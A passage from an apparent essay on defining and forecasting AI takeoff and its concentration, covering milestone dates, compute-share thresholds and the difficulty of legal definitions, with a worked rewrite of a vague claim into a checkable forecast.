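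Larsen makes a more radical proposal, which is to replace takeoff speeds with dates for milestones. He considers Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff arbitrary. His milestones include the automation of coding, of AI research and of nearly the whole economy, as well as a thousandfold increase in the energy people produce. A forecaster might say, for example, that AI will automate coding in 2027 and all AI research in 2029. People can then check the forecast without agreeing on what "slow" means.

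One commenter accepted that "fast" and "slow" are bad names, but objected that using dates instead would replace the deeper question of whether progress will be continuous with shallow forecasting. The commenter thought this question had been one of the main disagreements in AI safety for about a decade.

Suppose two people both expect two years between the automation of coding and the automation of AI research. One expects steady progress at many laboratories, while the other expects little progress for 23 months and then a breakthrough at one of them. They agree on the timing but disagree about what warning the world will get and whether anyone can catch up with the leader.

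Larsen doesn't want to ignore such disagreements. He urges people to discuss the concepts behind their forecasts, and to say so when they think a concept obscures something important. More milestones would also help, since the two forecasters would give different dates for when AI does half of all AI research. *takes on takeoff* suggests listing everything people care about, so that the definition of "discontinuity" no longer matters. This is close to Chalmers' method, though it depends on remembering to list the right things.

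Larsen's method partly carries over to concentration. A forecaster could predict that the first laboratory will automate AI research in June 2028 and the fifth in December 2028. This specifies a six-month lag and at least five laboratories, so it is more informative than "takeoff will be fairly distributed". However, concentration describes how a total is divided at a given time. Turning it into a milestone requires choosing a threshold, such as one company having half of the world's AI computing power, and predicting when it will first be reached. The company's share might fall below the threshold a month later, so the forecast should also state how long it will stay at or above it.

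Dates also can't show whether one laboratory has power over the others. Five laboratories might automate research within six months of one another because each developed its own method, or because the first licensed its system to the other four and kept the right to withdraw it. The dates would be the same in both cases, but in the second the first laboratory could decide whether the other four kept using its system.

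The best definition also depends on its purpose. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that found 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, distinguishes three purposes: to build AI, to study its effects on society and to regulate it. The same distinction applies to concentration. An engineer might ask how much of the necessary research one organisation could do by itself, while an economist might study how profits are divided. A regulator needs something officials can check, such as a company's computing power, even if it is only a proxy for something harder to measure.

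LawAI cites research by Murdick and others, who found that the definition of AI research affects which measures people use to compare countries' achievements, and therefore which country looks "ahead".

In law, people can't simply drop a disputed word as Chalmers recommends, because the word determines what the law covers. Courts in many countries rely on a term's ordinary meaning, so if a law restricted "concentrated AI development", a judge might interpret the phrase differently from Ngo or Barnett. Precise numbers avoid this problem but can become outdated. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a high-performance computer as one that could do 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade.

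### Rewriting a vague claim

"AI takeoff will be concentrated" could mean almost any of the things discussed so far. One way to make it precise is:

*On 31 December 2030, one company, together with its subsidiaries, will use more than half of the AI computing power running worldwide, measured in H100-equivalents.*

| Part of the claim | Choice | What another choice would change |
|---|---|---|
| What is held | Use of AI computing power | If ownership counted, a cloud company could qualify by renting chips to a hundred developers |
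| Actors | Companies, including subsidiaries | If countries counted by location, the United States would probably qualify already |
| Date | 31 December 2030 | A date tied to the automation of AI research would follow takeoff more closely, but people would have to agree on when that had happened |
| Measure | Share of H100-equivalents | A count of chips would treat slow and fast ones alike |
| Threshold | More than half | At 30%, the claim would be more likely to come true, but the company could be smaller than the rest combined |

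OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the claim would come true only with a large change. If one forecaster gives the claim a 5% probability and another gives it 40%, they disagree about the world.

The precise claim covers much less than the vague one. It could be true of the wrong company, for instance if one company passed the threshold but used most of its chips to recommend videos, while a rival with 15% of the compute and much better algorithms got far ahead of everyone else. It could also be false even if takeoff was concentrated, for instance if one company had 70% of the compute throughout 2029 and lost its lead in 2030. A company with 49% would miss the threshold, although it would hardly differ from one with 51%.

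If chips improve mainly at work that H100-equivalents don't measure, the unit might be as outdated by 2030 as the computer threshold of the 1990s. Changing the unit later would keep the measure relevant, but it could also change whose forecast counts as correct.

The rewritten claim also omits the cause. Two people might both give it a 40% chance, one because they expect a secret breakthrough and the other because they expect the government to merge the leading laboratories. They might want opposite policies despite making the same forecast. The claim doesn't convey the warning that many people hear in "concentrated" either, since it doesn't specify whether the company could use its computing power against anyone.

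Adding claims about algorithms, profits and the final say over AI could restore some of this. Forecasters could check each claim separately, but to reach a single verdict on the whole takeoff they would have to weight the claims, as an index of power weights its components.
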